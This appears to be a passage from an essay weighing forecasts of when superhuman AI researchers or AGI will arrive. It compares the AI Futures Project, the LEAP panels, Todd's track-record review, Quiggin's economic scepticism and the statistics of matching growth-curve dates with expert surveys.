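The evidence that moved them most was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. From it they inferred that AI assistance was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They then tried several ways of dating a superhuman AI researcher:

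| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate the research speed-up for each point on an ability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

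These dates look consistent, but most of the methods rely on recent data from one company. The earliest date is also fragile, because the median moved later when the forecasters kept only runs that also matched a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

Lifland and colleagues say that staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. The team also says it published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though it doubts that any would change the main conclusions. It could not determine why its previous model had been wrong. METR's figure for AI's share of the acceleration was a guess. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

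The condition about a deliberate slowdown also affects the dates. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar combined the group's dates with a separate panel's forecasts of such a slowdown, which moved the median for top-expert-dominating AI seven to nine months later. The calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely no matter how soon the technology would otherwise arrive.

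| Forecast | Made | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | Machines can do every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | Every occupation can be automated | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

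LEAP and the AI Futures Project still disagree after this matching. A top-expert-dominating AI would meet most of LEAP's definition of AGI, but it might be too expensive or not be on sale. The AI Futures forecasters give such an AI at least a 35% chance before 2028, while the LEAP experts give a 20% chance that there will be agreement by 2039 that AGI exists. The LEAP answers are six months older and predate METR's estimate, which explains part of the gap. But the AI Futures forecasters already expected automated coding in about 2028 before that estimate, so they were probably more optimistic than the LEAP experts even then.

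### Recent track records

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of AI progress with Todd's own forecasts and those of superforecasters, AI experts, the public and AI company leaders. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
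|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

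Todd's two forecasts were higher than most people's and were still much too low. The largest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize rank in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. An early success suggests that the experts expected a longer wait, although it doesn't make a 60% forecast wrong.

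AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they promised within six months took six to eighteen. Prominent optimists did worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Only one of the five forecasts it had settled by September came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included predictions that radiologists would become obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five forecasts chosen for being high-profile are a poor sample, but the pattern fits Todd's finding that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on economic output and employment so far. Benchmark scores have risen faster than forecasters expected, while predictions about working life have often been too early.

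The *AI 2027* scenario has also done fairly well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate later revised to about 75%. They graded their own work, but against numbers published in advance. The *State of AI Report* also grades its own predictions. Lee reports that of the ten from the previous year, two came true, five partly did and three failed.

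Todd's comparison covers one unusually fast period, and its questions are closely related. Systems that improve at mathematics often improve at programming and earn more money, so the four underestimates are not independent. Todd attributes many of the misses to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. Assuming that a faster trend would last was right for AI in those 18 months but badly wrong for world population after 1970.

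### Forecasts made decades ahead

Richard Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, assessed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. Fewer than half arrived in time. About 80% of those in computing and communications did, which Albright attributes to the steady fall in costs and rise in performance behind those forecasts. This is evidence that a well-measured trend can be extrapolated, even over thirty years, but not that a break in the trend can be predicted.

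Expertise helps on some long-range questions. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

Neither study shows whether anyone can date something as rare as an industrial revolution. Suppose one forecaster gives such an event a 1% chance each year and another gives 0.1%. The chance of 25 years without one is 78% under the first forecast and 98% under the second, so 25 uneventful years would be only weak evidence for the second. Track records on rare events therefore build up too slowly to identify good forecasters.

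Vinge's 1993 article is one of the few old singularity forecasts that readers can now check. According to *How's that Singularity coming along?*, the article predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in 2023 without this happening, though Vinge's outer limit of 2030 is still ahead. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, Vinge's thirty-year forecast will have been wrong by only a few years. But its closeness may only be luck, because many people have predicted superhuman AI. Vinge himself quoted Charles Platt's complaint that enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years.

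### The sceptics' case

The economist John Quiggin thinks we can infer little about the rest of the economy from progress in computing. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) consists mostly of a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. In the review, Quiggin argued that people who work with computers mistake rapid change in their own field for rapid change everywhere. Transport, he wrote, had hardly improved. His review copy had taken six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as it would have taken by steamship a century before, although anyone online could download shelves of books in minutes. He also argued that recent biotechnology had produced nothing comparable to penicillin or the contraceptive pill.

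In the follow-up, Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the question is how demand for computation responds to falling prices. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, here written η. If η stays constant, the quantity people buy is proportional to p^(−η), where p is the price, and total spending is proportional to

p × p^(−η) = p^(1−η)

If the price of computation falls to a tenth and η, the price elasticity of demand, is 1, people buy ten times as much and spend the same amount. With an η of 1.2, spending rises by 58%, and with an η of 0.8, it falls by 37%. If prices kept falling, computation's share of the economy would keep growing at an η of 1.2 and keep shrinking at 0.8. Quiggin says that η has been close to 1 for decades, so computing's share has stayed broadly constant.

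Quiggin thinks AI would take over the economy if superintelligent agents were developed. If they were not, AI would transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, but leave others largely unaffected, and most of the money invested in data centres would be lost. Quiggin finds the second outcome slightly more plausible at present, but says no one can be sure.

But η could change. Most past computers helped people do their jobs, while an AI system that could do the whole job could also be paid for with money now spent on wages. An elasticity measured before such systems existed is therefore weak evidence about demand for them. The revenue figures in Todd's comparison also show spending on AI rising fast, although Quiggin cites evidence that it has recently levelled off.

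Quiggin's argument works better against forecasts of explosive economic growth than against forecasts about AI research, because a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 even if transport and medicine changed slowly for years. The post's subtitle puts superhuman AI 20 years away "like fusion power", which seems to be a joke about deadlines that keep moving back rather than an estimate.

### When two dates agree

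Agreement between a growth curve and a panel would be good evidence if the two were independent. Roodman's date of 2047 is nearly independent of the researchers' forecast, because it is based on estimates of world output to 2019 rather than on AI benchmarks. But its match with the researchers' date, also 2047, is fragile. Starting from the economy's actual growth rate would move Roodman's date to about 2069, and the survey's date was 2060 only a year earlier. The two dates also refer to different events.

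Because so many curves have been published, it is also easy to find one that matches an expert's forecast. The singularity dates compared earlier run from 1981 to 2175, and any year an expert names from 2019 to 2061 is within five years of at least one of them.

A match between a growth curve's date and an expert's date is weaker evidence for the curve if the forecaster tried many curves. Suppose the right curve would match the expert's date 80% of the time and a wrong one would match it 10% of the time. If the forecaster chose a single curve in advance, a match multiplies the odds that it is right by eight. If the forecaster tried ten curves independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one would match even if all ten were wrong. A match then multiplies the odds that one of the ten is right by only about 1.4.

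Forecasts specifically about AI rely on shared evidence much more than Roodman's does. METR's time horizons appear in LEAP's questions, in the AI Futures Project's model and in many curve fits. Mowshowitz says several well-known forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR's report on Anthropic, and asks why they had not already reacted to similar statements from the AI companies. Their new dates rest mostly on the same evidence, so if METR overestimated the acceleration, all of them are probably too early.

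The methods also share older ideas. Kurzweil and Cotra both compared computing power with the brain, so agreement between them would partly reflect that shared approach. Survey respondents may have read either of them, and a researcher who answers 2045 because Kurzweil made that year famous provides no additional evidence for it.

### Which forecast to use

Recent trends, and models that use them, deserve the most weight in forecasts of measured AI abilities over the next year or two. A panel's forecasts can quickly go out of date. LEAP's experts expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

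A probability somewhat below 50% seems reasonable for a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. The AI Futures forecasters know the evidence well, but in under two years their published forecasts have been both too fast and too slow. Other forecasters' recent underestimates are a good reason not to go much lower.

Panels become more useful for events ten to thirty years away, because a trend measured over two years could easily end before then. LEAP's wide ranges are an advantage at that distance, and its members can consider regulation, investment and public opposition, which most curves omit. Its record on benchmarks is a reason to put somewhat more weight on the early end of its ranges. Large surveys are better for learning what AI researchers believe as a group than for dating an event, given the gap between 2047 and 2116.

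A growth-curve date deserves more weight when the forecaster chose the event and curve beforehand, the date stays the same as new data arrive, and the growth rate is still rising. Population's growth rate is no longer rising, and by 2019 Roodman's output data had stopped showing the predicted acceleration. METR could provide a useful check for AI by repeating its assessment at Anthropic with the same index and publishing results from other companies alongside it.
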